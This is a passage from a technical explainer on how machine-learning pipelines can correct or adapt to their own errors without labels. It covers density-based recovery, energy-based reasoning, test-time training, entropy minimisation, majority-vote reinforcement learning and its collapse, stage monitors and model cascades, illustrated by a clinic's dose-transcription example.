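The third step is simple because of the first. Since the coordinates change exactly as the robot moves, the gradient of $q$ is already a movement command. The robot combines the two policies $\pi$ and $\pi_R$, with a weight $w$ that rises with the density:

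$$\tilde\pi(s) = w\,\pi(s) + (1-w)\,\pi_R(s), \qquad \pi_R(s) = \eta\,\nabla_z q(z)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the recovery movements. In familiar positions the cloned policy mostly controls the arm, and elsewhere the recovery policy does. Unlike DAgger, this needs no expert to label the unfamiliar positions.

The table shows how often the robot completed each task.

| Test | Behaviour cloning | With recovery |
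|---|---|---|
| Pick up a small object and drop it in a container | 25% | 55% |
| The same, after training on actions recorded one step late | 0% | 50% |
| The same, after someone displaced the gripper | 10% | 70% |
| Push the object to a target | 20% | 25% |

In the test with late actions, the wrong action labels did not affect the density estimate, because it uses only the positions in the demonstrations. The experiments were small, though. Reichlin and colleagues ran 20 trials of the basic pick-and-drop task, so the first row compares five successes with eleven. If they ran as many trials of pushing, recovery added one success.

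The method also has limits that follow from its formulas. For a single Gaussian, the gradient of the density is about 30,000 times weaker at five standard deviations from the centre than at one, so recovery should work best close to familiar positions. The gradient of the log density would not fade this way. Because the density depends on the object's initial position, the recovery policy would also steer towards the wrong place if someone moved the object halfway through.

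### Reasoning as descent on a learned energy

The same idea can guide reasoning if a network learns which answers fit a given problem, instead of which states are common overall. Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, trained a network to give every candidate answer $y$ to a problem $x$ a number $E(x, y)$, its *energy*, which should be lowest for the correct answer. Reasoning starts from a random candidate and repeatedly lowers its energy:

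$$y^{t} = y^{t-1} - \lambda\,\nabla_y E(x, y^{t-1})$$

The descent stops when the energy no longer changes, so a harder problem can take more steps. If $E$ were $-\log p(y)$, each step would point in the same direction as a denoiser's correction. But here the energy also depends on the original problem at every step, which is a form of re-grounding. Training is also supervised, because it reduces the distance between the descent's result and the known answer.

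Du and colleagues argue that checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, in a logic puzzle made of many short clauses, an energy function that counts the violated clauses is quick to compute, while solving the puzzle takes exponential time in the worst case under a standard assumption. A compact energy function can therefore exist for a hard problem, but small downhill steps may not reach its lowest point.

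They trained on smaller or easier problems and tested on larger or harder ones. The table shows errors, where lower is better.

| Task | Energy method, familiar difficulty | Energy method, harder | Best other method, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 0.0003 | 0.0021 | 0.1577 |
| Shortest path in a graph | 0.0274 | 0.0464 | 0.1083 |
| Connected parts of a graph | 0.1424 | 0.2171 | 0.2766 |
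| Completing a matrix | 0.0183 | 0.2074 | 0.2102 |
| Inverting a matrix | 0.0108 | 0.2083 | 0.2123 |

The energy method had the lowest error on every harder test, but its advantage on the two matrix tasks was negligible. Its error on matrix inversion rose 19-fold, so extra steps did not make up for a learned energy that was wrong on unfamiliar problems. A successor, *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (2024), replaces the single energy with a sequence of energies to make the descent easier.

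*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) applied the descent to a model's internal state instead of to the answer. The model solved 99.9% of the puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme benchmark and took 345 times less computation to run than the next-best model. Every Sudoku is the same size, so the benchmark does not test performance on larger problems.

With any corrector, a system can settle into a wrong answer as firmly as into a right one. To address this, Chen and colleagues also add a training loss, which requires known answers because it encourages the state to settle when the answer is correct and to keep moving when it is wrong.

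### Discrete states and trained self-correction

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, tested several ways to keep a model's internal states stable over more steps than in training. Each problem is a set of equations such as $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}$, with arithmetic modulo 23. They trained the models on problems with up to 32 variables and tested them on problems with up to 128. A problem counted as solved only if every variable was correct.

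The full model applies the same network layers repeatedly, and each pass should work out the next layer of variables. Training supplies the correct values after every pass. The model then converts its internal state into discrete symbols, including a whole number for each variable it has solved, and starts the next pass from those symbols. This removes small drifts. If 14 is the closest value to the internal state, the next pass starts from exactly 14. To teach the model to correct itself, the researchers randomly changed some of these values during training, and the model had to restore the correct ones.

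| Model | Performance as problems grow |
|---|---|
| Trained only on final answers | Fails on all but small problems |
| Writes out its reasoning as text | Nearly perfect up to 32 variables, some success at about 40, then a rapid decline |
| Supervised after every pass, continuous states | Better, but declines slowly |
| The same, with discrete states | Much better |
| The same, with self-correction | Nearly perfect up to 128 variables |

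The evidence for discrete states is clearer than that for self-correction. Self-correction did not significantly improve models with two layers per pass, and worked only in those with four. The best model with self-correction was also wider and deeper than the best one without it, so comparing the two does not separate the effects of training and size. One two-layer model without self-correction solved 99.98% of the out-of-distribution test problems, although the researchers had selected it as the best of several training runs.

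The model can correct a value because its state still contains the equations. If $x_{23}$ is wrong, the model can recompute it by adding $x_7$ and $x_{42}$ again. A model of normal states could not do this, because a wrong 7 looks as normal as a correct 8.

### Why "fifty" passes through unchanged

The prescription pipeline has the same difficulty. Suppose a corrector has learned that the usual doses of a drug are 15 mg and 50 mg, that both are equally common, and that recorded values scatter around them with a standard deviation of 5 mg. It leaves a recorded dose of 50 mg unchanged and moves one of 40 mg to 50 mg. If the doctor said "fifteen", the recorded dose of 50 mg keeps its 35 mg error, and the error in the recorded dose of 40 mg grows from 25 mg to 35 mg.

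Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples lie among the normal states, so a corrector trained only to reconstruct normal states cannot protect against all of them. They suggest that adversarial training could teach the corrector to move such states to regions where the network performs well, but this training requires labels.

A corrector could instead act earlier, before the recogniser has settled on a word. The accent may have moved the recogniser's internal state only slightly away from "fifteen", and the corrector could then move it back. Once the state is closer to "fifty", correction would move it further towards the wrong word, so the corrector has to act while errors are still small. Working on internal states may also require a smaller model. In small networks that classified handwritten digits, Lamb and colleagues found that an autoencoder could be much smaller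 if it detected adversarial examples in the hidden layers rather than in the original pictures.

A corrector can also learn which states are normal for a given input, instead of which are normal overall. *Image Segmentation by Iterative Inference from Conditional Score Estimation* (2017) uses a denoising autoencoder this way to refine the output of a separate network that divides pictures into regions. A corrector in the clinic could receive the recording and learn that "fifty" is an unlikely transcript of that sound. But if it learned from the same familiar accents as the recogniser, it might make the same mistake.

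### New inputs forced into old patterns

A corrector can also damage a correct state. Suppose doctors start prescribing the drug at 30 mg. The corrector above would change 30 to about 16, because 15 is the nearest dose it has learned. The dose-checking stage would then receive an ordinary number and approve it. Autoencoders tend to make this kind of change. *On the relation between statistical learning and perceptual distances* (2021) explains that training hardly covers very unlikely inputs, so the network tends to project them onto familiar ones.

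Repeated correction can make even random noise look familiar. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli applied a denoiser repeatedly to such noise and got images with natural-looking contours and shading, usually in fewer than 40 steps. A state that looks normal after correction is therefore no evidence that the original state was sound.

It would help if the corrector could recognise new kinds of input and leave them alone, but low density is not a reliable sign that an input is new. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the pictures they were trained on.

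Suppose, for example, that a valid state consists of 100 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density is a constant minus half the sum of their squares. That sum is about 100 for a typical state and 0 for a state of all zeros, so the all-zero state has a density about $e^{50}$ times higher. Yet it would practically never occur, because vastly more states have a sum near 100. A corrector that kept increasing the density would push every valid state towards all zeros.

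A test that flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones can easily detect the all-zero state, but it cannot distinguish a wrong state from one that is merely new. For the same reason, limiting correction to low-density states, as the robot's recovery policy does, would not prevent a new dose from being wrongly corrected.

Trusted measurements offer more protection. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli also restored pictures from incomplete measurements. At each step, they let the denoiser change only what the measurements didn't determine, and pulled the rest back towards the measured values. If a nurse had typed the 30 mg dose from a written order, a corrector built on this principle could repair a misspelt drug name without altering the dose. Anything the measurements don't determine still comes from familiar examples. When very little of a picture had been measured, they aimed for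 a plausible picture more than a faithful copy of the original.

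## Can a system adapt to new data without labels?

The corrector in the clinic changed a new dose of 30 mg to an old one because it had stopped learning. Developers could instead let a model keep learning from the inputs it receives in use, so that after a few weeks of 30 mg prescriptions it would treat the new dose as normal. Those inputs come without correct answers, so training has to improve a quantity that can be computed without them. Whether adaptation helps depends on how closely that quantity tracks accuracy.

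### Test-time training

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used the rotation task to adapt a network to each new picture. Their network has shared layers that feed two branches, one to name the object and one to predict the rotation. The procedure works like this:

1. Before release, train the whole network on both tasks with labelled pictures.
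2. When a new picture arrives, make randomly cropped and flipped copies, rotate them, and take ten training steps on the rotation task. Only the shared layers change.
3. Name the object with the updated shared layers and the original object branch.
4. Discard the update, and start the next picture from the released model.

An online version keeps each update and takes only one step per picture, so it can accumulate information about the new conditions.

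Let $g_m$ be the gradient of the object-naming loss with respect to the shared layers, and $g_s$ the gradient of the rotation loss. If the naming loss $\ell_m$ has curvature of at most $c$, a step of size $\eta$ on the rotation task gives

$$\ell_m(\theta - \eta g_s) \le \ell_m(\theta) - \eta\, g_m \cdot g_s + \frac{c\,\eta^2}{2}\,\|g_s\|^2$$

A small enough step therefore helps if $g_m \cdot g_s$ is positive, meaning that the two tasks' gradients for the shared layers point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues prove a result of this kind for convex models, but deep networks aren't convex. Developers can compare the two gradients on labelled training pictures, but they can't compute $g_m$ for a new picture without its label.

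The results on video frames suggest that the agreement varies by object. Test-time training raised a network's accuracy on dogs from 15.5% without adaptation to 21.6%, but its accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues point out that predicting rotation is a more meaningful task for dogs than for airplanes. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) notes that the horizon in outdoor scenes can reveal the rotation, so a network can solve the task without learning anything about the objects. Its method instead hides 75% of each picture and trains the network to fill in the hidden parts. *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) returns to rotation, training a language model that accepts pictures to state the rotation in words.

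On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the online version was often more than ten percentage points more accurate than the unadapted network, and never more than 0.2 points less accurate. On the larger ImageNet images, the online version's accuracy was still rising after 50,000 examples. Each of these tests used a single kind of corruption throughout, which favours a method that carries its updates forward.

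### Entropy minimisation

*Entropy* measures how unsure a prediction is. If a model gives answer $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a trained classifier to new data without labels by lowering the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. For each batch of inputs, the method recalculates the averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its internal values. It then takes a training step on the scales and shifts applied after normalisation, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The method relies on confident predictions being right more often than unsure ones.

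Suppose a recogniser has to choose between "fifteen" and "fifty", and gives "fifteen" the probability $p$. Let $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is positive when "fifteen" is ahead. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p)$$

so a training step of size $\eta$ replaces $z$ with $z + \eta z p(1-p)$. Whichever word is ahead gains. With $\eta = 5$, the probability of "fifteen" changes as follows.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
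|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fifteen" slightly ahead | 60% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| "Fifty" slightly ahead | 40% | 29% | 14% | 5% |

If the doctor said "fifteen", the system becomes more confident in a correct guess in the first row and in a wrong guess in the second. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20 in both rows, so the drop doesn't show whether the guess is right.

Tent works on batches partly because a single prediction can always reach zero entropy by assigning all the probability to its leading answer. In a batch, the predictions share parameters and influence one another. Suppose the recogniser gives "fifteen" 70% on two recordings and 40% on a third, and the update can only add the same amount to all three values of $z$. After one step with $\eta = 5$, the influence of the two clearer recordings raises the third to 71%. This corrects the third prediction if the doctor said "fifteen", but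 creates an error if the doctor said "fifty".

On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Tent cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recalculating the averages and variances alone cut it to 17.3%, so nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from a step that doesn't involve confidence. On corrupted ImageNet images, the error rate was 49.9% with recalculation alone and 44.0% with Tent.

Tent failed when most of the model's initial predictions were wrong. A classifier trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. For a classifier trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, the initial error rate was 18.2%, and one pass over the data with Tent reduced it to 10.0%.

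Later methods try to learn only from trustworthy predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which updates the model only on inputs whose prediction entropy is below a threshold. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) explains that adapting to high-entropy inputs can lower accuracy, and warns that errors can build up as adaptation continues. An entropy filter removes low-confidence mistakes, but it would keep a recogniser's incorrect "fifty" if the recogniser were 95% sure of it.

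### Gradual self-training

A model may cope with a large change in its data if the change happens in small steps. Suppose a recogniser separates "fifteen" from "fifty" by a single measurement of the sound. Recordings of "fifteen" measure about −1, recordings of "fifty" measure about +1, and the model's boundary is at 0. Each month, ageing microphones raise every measurement by 0.5. After four months, "fifteen" measures about +1 and "fifty" about +3, so the original model labels both words "fifty".

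*Gradual self-training* retrains the model each month on its own latest answers, called pseudo-labels. After the first shift, the two words lie at −0.5 and 1.5. The old boundary still separates them, so the pseudo-labels are correct and retraining can move the boundary to 0.5 before the next shift. If all four shifts had come at once, every pseudo-label would have been "fifty" and retraining would have achieved nothing.

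In 2020, Ananya Kumar, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang proved a bound on the error after $T$ such shifts. With an initial error $\varepsilon_0$ and $n$ unlabelled examples per shift, it has the form

$$e^{O(T)}\left(\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log T}{n}}\right)\right)$$

Their proof bounds the error after each shift by a multiple of the error before it, so the multiples compound. If the bound doubled with each shift, then starting from a 1% error it would exceed 100% at the seventh shift and no longer guarantee anything.

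Haoxiang Wang, Bo Li and Han Zhao replaced this in 2022 with a bound that adds:

$$\tilde O\!\left(\varepsilon_0 + T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average distance between one month's data distribution and the next, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The analysis splits each month into two changes. First the data move while the model stays the same. If the model and its loss vary smoothly, this raises the error by at most an amount proportional to the distance moved. Then the model retrains on its own answers, which it already fits perfectly, so the new model can differ from the old one only because the sample is finite. Each change can add to the existing error but doesn't multiply it. If each month added one percentage point, an initial error of 1% would reach 8% after seven shifts.

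The additive bound rules out compounding error, but it doesn't prove that retraining helps. The first half of the same argument shows that a model that never retrained would also gain error at most in proportion to $T\Delta$. Retraining helps in the microphone example because the two words stay well apart while they move, which is a much stronger assumption than smoothness.

Sun and colleagues ran a related experiment with the rotation task instead of pseudo-labels. As they made pictures progressively noisier, every method's error rose, but more slowly with online test-time training than with a fixed model.

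### Majority votes as rewards

A language model can also produce pseudo-labels by sampling many answers to the same question. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in a method they called test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training then uses 32 of these attempts, gives a reward of 1 to those that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest, and makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The table shows accuracy before and after training on each benchmark's questions, without their answers.

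| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains were large on the first three benchmarks, which test mathematics. They were small on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and one model got slightly worse. The trained models also did better than the original model's majority vote, which would be the expected upper limit if training only taught a model to always give its most common answer.

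### Collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why such training can go wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer to a question, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training on one round of votes ran to completion, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

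$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor each round, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the factor is 2, a probability of 40% becomes 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Actual training takes only one step per round, so the probability rises more slowly, but He and colleagues prove that it still tends to 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same. They show that rewards based on confidence or entropy have a similar effect, so this resembles the two-word example on a larger scale.

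In one set of experiments, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, it did as well when trained on the majority vote among its own answers as when trained on the true answers. Later, agreement among its answers kept rising while accuracy fell. Nearly every setting tested eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The timing depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5B reasoning model stayed stable throughout.

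Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. To explain this, He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. Training on the 40 problems of one AMC test also avoided collapse and improved results on AIME, which is consistent with how Zuo and colleagues used the method.

Average accuracy can rise even as accuracy on individual problems falls. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each problem through training. They found that 44.5% of problems were reliably solvable from the start, accuracy fell on a further 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The last two figures are not quite comparable, because a partial decline counts toward the 21.6% but only a complete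 change counts toward the 0.7%. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems even though the average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

Lin and colleagues found that correct answers to these problems often disappear early in training. On the problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer at first won about 58% of the votes, but by the last third of training it hardly ever won. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the *extinction window*. One sign that the window is ending can be detected without labels. The majority answers stop changing from one step to the next, and accuracy drops afterwards. However, answers also stabilize when training succeeds, so this sign alone can't distinguish success from failure.

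### Can a wrong vote still teach something?

He and colleagues also trained a model on only 32 problems, chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model never learned to solve them, but it improved on AIME and AMC. Their theory for single problems doesn't predict this improvement.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the effect of wrong votes should be examined across a batch rather than one problem at a time. Each training step adds up the gradients from a batch of problems to update the parameters they all share. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if its error points in the same direction as the errors on other problems.

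Suppose each of $B$ problems contributes a useful push of 0.1 in a common direction and an error of size 1 in a direction of its own. The useful pushes add up to $0.1B$. The errors are unrelated, so they largely cancel, and their sum grows only like $\sqrt{B}$. With 100 problems, both totals are 10. With 10,000, the useful total is 1,000 and the error total is 100. If all the errors pointed the same way, they would add up to $B$, which is ten times the useful total at any batch size.

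Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B with different rewards. The last column of the table compares the direction of each resulting update with the direction of the update from true answers. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Agreement in direction |
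|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Random errors in the scores were harmless, but the same share of errors was ruinous when they followed a rule. Errors from majority votes behaved like random ones on all five models tested.

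However, even when individual steps were right, training on majority votes helped less than training on true answers. On MATH-500, 20 steps with true answers raised Qwen3-4B's majority-vote accuracy from 74.7% to 84.5%, while 20 steps with majority votes raised it only to 77.2%. The errors of successive steps were also slightly correlated, so they accumulated faster than independent errors would.

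### When each account applies

These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Wilson and colleagues studied the first 20 steps, with new, varied problems at each step. The study by He and colleagues also found that votes work about as well as true answers early on. The collapse came after the model had gone through thousands of problems, which gave small shared errors time to build up. Lin and colleagues found the most damage in the weakest model. Only 0.8% of MATH-500 problems got worse for Qwen3-4B, which was already reliable on most of them.

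The two papers are harder to reconcile on repetition. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate if a model keeps returning to the same problems, but He and colleagues got their most stable results that way. Perhaps wrong answers do become entrenched on the repeated problems, as they did on the 32 chosen ones, but don't spread to others. Cancellation can't explain everything either, because He and colleagues sometimes trained on one problem at a time and still saw the model's answers to two unrelated problems go from wrong to right. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, so some of the gains may come from better use of abilities the models already had.

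For the clinic, the kind of error matters more than the adaptation method. If an accent causes the system to transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty", the same error will occur for every doctor with that accent. Errors from an external shift are often shared like this, so a larger batch of recordings would reinforce the mistake instead of averaging it out.

### Checking the votes

One way to avoid rewarding a popular mistake is to check the answer with something other than the model. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to propose an answer. A pipeline then restates the problem formally and looks for a proof of the answer in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. If it finds a proof, responses with that answer earn the reward. Otherwise, the majority answer receives a penalty and the more popular of the remaining answers receive some credit. The paper reports accuracy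 comparable to that of training with true answers.

A correct majority answer can receive a penalty, because a check can also fail when the translation into Lean or the search for a proof goes wrong. Even a successful proof may not confirm the answer, because the translation may have changed the problem slightly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses outside tools to overturn popular wrong answers. Neither approach would help much with the doctor's recording, because no program can prove what someone said.

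Other safeguards use only the model's answers. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show why a narrow win is especially risky. The standard training method rescales rewards within each group of responses, so if a share $f$ of them earns the reward, each one pushes the model with a strength of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

Each response that gives the winning answer gets a weight of 3 in training if that answer has 10% of the votes, but only 0.5 if it has 80%. Yan and colleagues therefore accept a majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and uncertain. With 32 samples per question, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks from 41.6% to 49.3%. Most of the gain came from one benchmark where ordinary voting had failed, and the average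 gain on the other four was 2.8 points.

A vote threshold can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to catch such mistakes by adding a second vote, from a copy of the model briefly trained to avoid its usual responses. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. An answer that falls from 60% to 10% scores 0.17, while one that rises from 30% to 40% scores 0.34 and is chosen over it. On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 50.2% with ordinary voting, 50.9% with two votes and 53.5% with true answers as labels.

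Lin and colleagues' method acts directly on the extinction window. While the majority answer is still changing, it gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It often skips problems where a once-disputed answer has become fixed. The method raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 5.1 points over ordinary voting on three models.

### When one stage adapts and the next does not

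Suppose the clinic's recogniser adapts to the new accent but the extractor doesn't change. The adaptation changes the distribution of transcripts the extractor receives, which is a self-induced shift. If the recogniser improves from 70% to 80% accuracy while the extractor falls from 95% to 80% on the new transcripts, the product rule gives a combined accuracy of 64%, down from 66.5%. The extractor would need just over 83% accuracy to break even. Retraining it on the new transcripts may not fix this, since a better upstream model can make a system worse even after the downstream model is retrained.

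Test-time training addresses this question within a single network. The shared layers adapt, while the branch that names the object stays fixed and receives their new output. This worked in Sun and colleagues' tests, but they had trained the shared layers and both branches together from the start. A recogniser and an extractor from different teams lack this joint training, so a task that improves the recogniser's features may do little to help the extractor.

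Tent offers a different kind of link, because it measures confidence at the network's final output. A pipeline could copy this by adjusting the recogniser until the extractor became more confident. This would at least take the downstream stage into account, but the extractor is fully confident about "fifty milligrams", so the adjustment would reinforce that error.

Label-free training can also change the form of a model's output. According to He and colleagues, rewarding the probability of a whole answer made answers too short, because every extra word lowers the probability, and rewarding low entropy made the model repeat itself. Wilson and colleagues used a fixed program to find the final answer in each response, and the share of responses it could parse fell from 84% to 75% between steps 8 and 20. The accuracy of the majority answer stayed level over the same steps, so measuring only that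 would have missed the problem.

If the recogniser adapts continuously, an extractor retrained on Monday's transcripts may be out of date by Friday. Engineers can avoid this by grouping updates into occasional releases. They would run a cascaded test on each new recogniser, retrain the extractor if necessary, and deploy both at once.

### Resets and a small labelled check set

The standard version of test-time training returns to the released model after every input, so a bad update can spoil only one prediction. On video frames, its average accuracy was 45.2%, against 45.4% for the version that kept its updates. Resetting lowers accuracy more when the new conditions persist, because each reset discards what the model has learned about them. Resetting at the end of each clinic session would be a compromise, since the next doctor may have a different accent.

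Engineers need some labelled examples to decide whether to keep an update. Even a small set can reveal a collapse that doesn't show up in entropy or agreement. The examples have to come from the new conditions, because old recordings only show whether the model has become worse under the old ones. In a pipeline, the test should score the final dose as well as the transcript.

A small check set measures accuracy only roughly. With 100 recordings and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is three percentage points, so a decline of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Testing the old and new versions on the same recordings makes the comparison more sensitive. Rare errors need more data or deliberately chosen examples. If the recogniser confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" in 1% of recordings, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and it takes about 300 recordings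 to reduce that chance to 5%. The clinic would do better to fill much of its check set with doses that sound alike.

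## Can a system find its own bad steps without labels?

The clinic can use a labelled check set to measure how often its pipeline goes wrong, but not to find which of this morning's prescriptions are wrong. To catch a single bad step, the system needs a warning sign it can compute while it runs, without the correct answer.

### Monitors inside the stages

In *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) attached monitors to the stages of four existing systems. One steered a car, one tracked objects in video, one transcribed speech and one handled requests such as hotel bookings. The monitors used two kinds of score, neither of which requires labels.

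An *outlier score* measures how unusual a stage's internal state is. The researchers recorded the output of the stage's second-to-last layer on its training data. They then measured either how far a new state lay from the centre of those records or how thinly the records were spread around it. An *uncertainty score* measures how easily a stage's output changes. They ran the stage ten times with a random tenth of its units switched off. If $p$ is the normal output and $p_i$ the output of run $i$, one version of the score is the average distance between them:

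$$u = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathrm{dist}(p_i, p)$$

To test the scores, the researchers corrupted the inputs in five ways at three strengths. Swapping characters in users' messages lowered one dialogue system's success rate from 70.5% to 3.2%.

The table shows how often the outlier score was higher for mildly corrupted video than for the clean version. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 the corrupted frames usually score as more normal than the clean ones.

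| Corruption | Detector, distance | Detector, density | Tracker, distance | Tracker, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Motion blur | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Low contrast | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Snow | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Pixelation | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The density score worked perfectly for the object-detection stage but was misleading for the tracking stage. Density is an unreliable measure of novelty in general. Earlier generative models had assigned higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

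A score can also fall as conditions get worse, which might lead an engineer to conclude that the inputs are improving. When the researchers deleted characters from users' messages, the distance score in the language-understanding stage rose in 98% of cases with light damage, and in 80% when the damage went from light to moderate. When it went from moderate to heavy, the score rose in only 16% of cases, although the system's success rate fell from 31.5% to 13.7%.

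Wang and colleagues also let the systems reject doubtful cases, using simple combinations of the two kinds of score. This improved performance on corrupted data by up to 38%. Rejecting hard cases raises the average on the rest, so the gain means little without the share of cases rejected. The researchers also found that only some stages' scores correlated strongly with errors in the final output. Finding out which stages' scores matter requires labels, even though computing the scores does not, because someone has to know when the system was wrong.

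In the clinic, a monitor inside the recogniser might well react to the unfamiliar accent, but one inside the extractor would stay silent.

### Confidence that decides which model answers

Some systems act on a warning sign automatically. In a *model cascade*, a small model answers if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the input to a larger model. (This kind of cascade chooses between models, while the cascaded test concerns models in sequence.) Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, studied a cascade in which the small model keeps an input if it gives its leading answer a probability of at least 70%. They had fine-tuned the small model on labelled clean images to give high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones.

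On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the cascade was 92.2% accurate, compared with 94.1% for the large model alone and 75.2% for the small one, and it used about 60% of the large model's energy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 74.4% accurate, compared with 77.1% for the large model, and used a tenth of the energy.

Corrupted pictures upset it in three ways:

- On CIFAR-10 with noise, the large model was still useful, but the small model's confidence no longer showed when to call it. With light noise, the large model was 84% accurate and the small one 67%. A score for the quality of these decisions, where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means choosing perfectly, fell from 0.69 on clean pictures to about 0.35 under noise. The cascade lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy that better decisions would have recovered.
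- On CIFAR-100 with heavy noise, both models fell to about 10% or below, so there was nothing to gain from calling the large one.
- When pictures deteriorated gradually over 30 frames, the small model called for help less often. On CIFAR-10, it passed on 34% to 39% of the pictures instead of 50.5%, while accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%.

The third failure is the hardest to notice from outside the system. The cascade's answers changed less from frame to frame than they did on the undamaged sequence, up to 67% less in simulated weather. An operator without labels could easily mistake this steadiness for reliability.

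Mitra and colleagues kept the threshold fixed at 70%. They propose adjusting it when inputs deteriorate, but that would require another monitor to detect the deterioration. Changing the threshold would also not help with heavy noise on CIFAR-100.

### Dividing the error between two stages

Engineers can do considerably better at finding bad steps when they have labels. *Conformal prediction* puts an interval around a model's prediction, wide enough to contain the correct value at a chosen rate. It sets the width from the model's errors on held-out examples with known answers. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) extends the method to show which of two stages causes the uncertainty.

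Let the upstream stage estimate an intermediate value $x$, and call its estimate $\hat x$. The downstream stage $\hat\mu_2$ then predicts the final value $y$. Each calibration example supplies the original input, the correct $x$ and the correct $y$, which allows an oracle test and a cascaded test on the same case:

$$R_2 = |y - \hat\mu_2(x)|, \qquad R = |y - \hat\mu_2(\hat x)|, \qquad \Delta R_1 = |R_2 - R|$$

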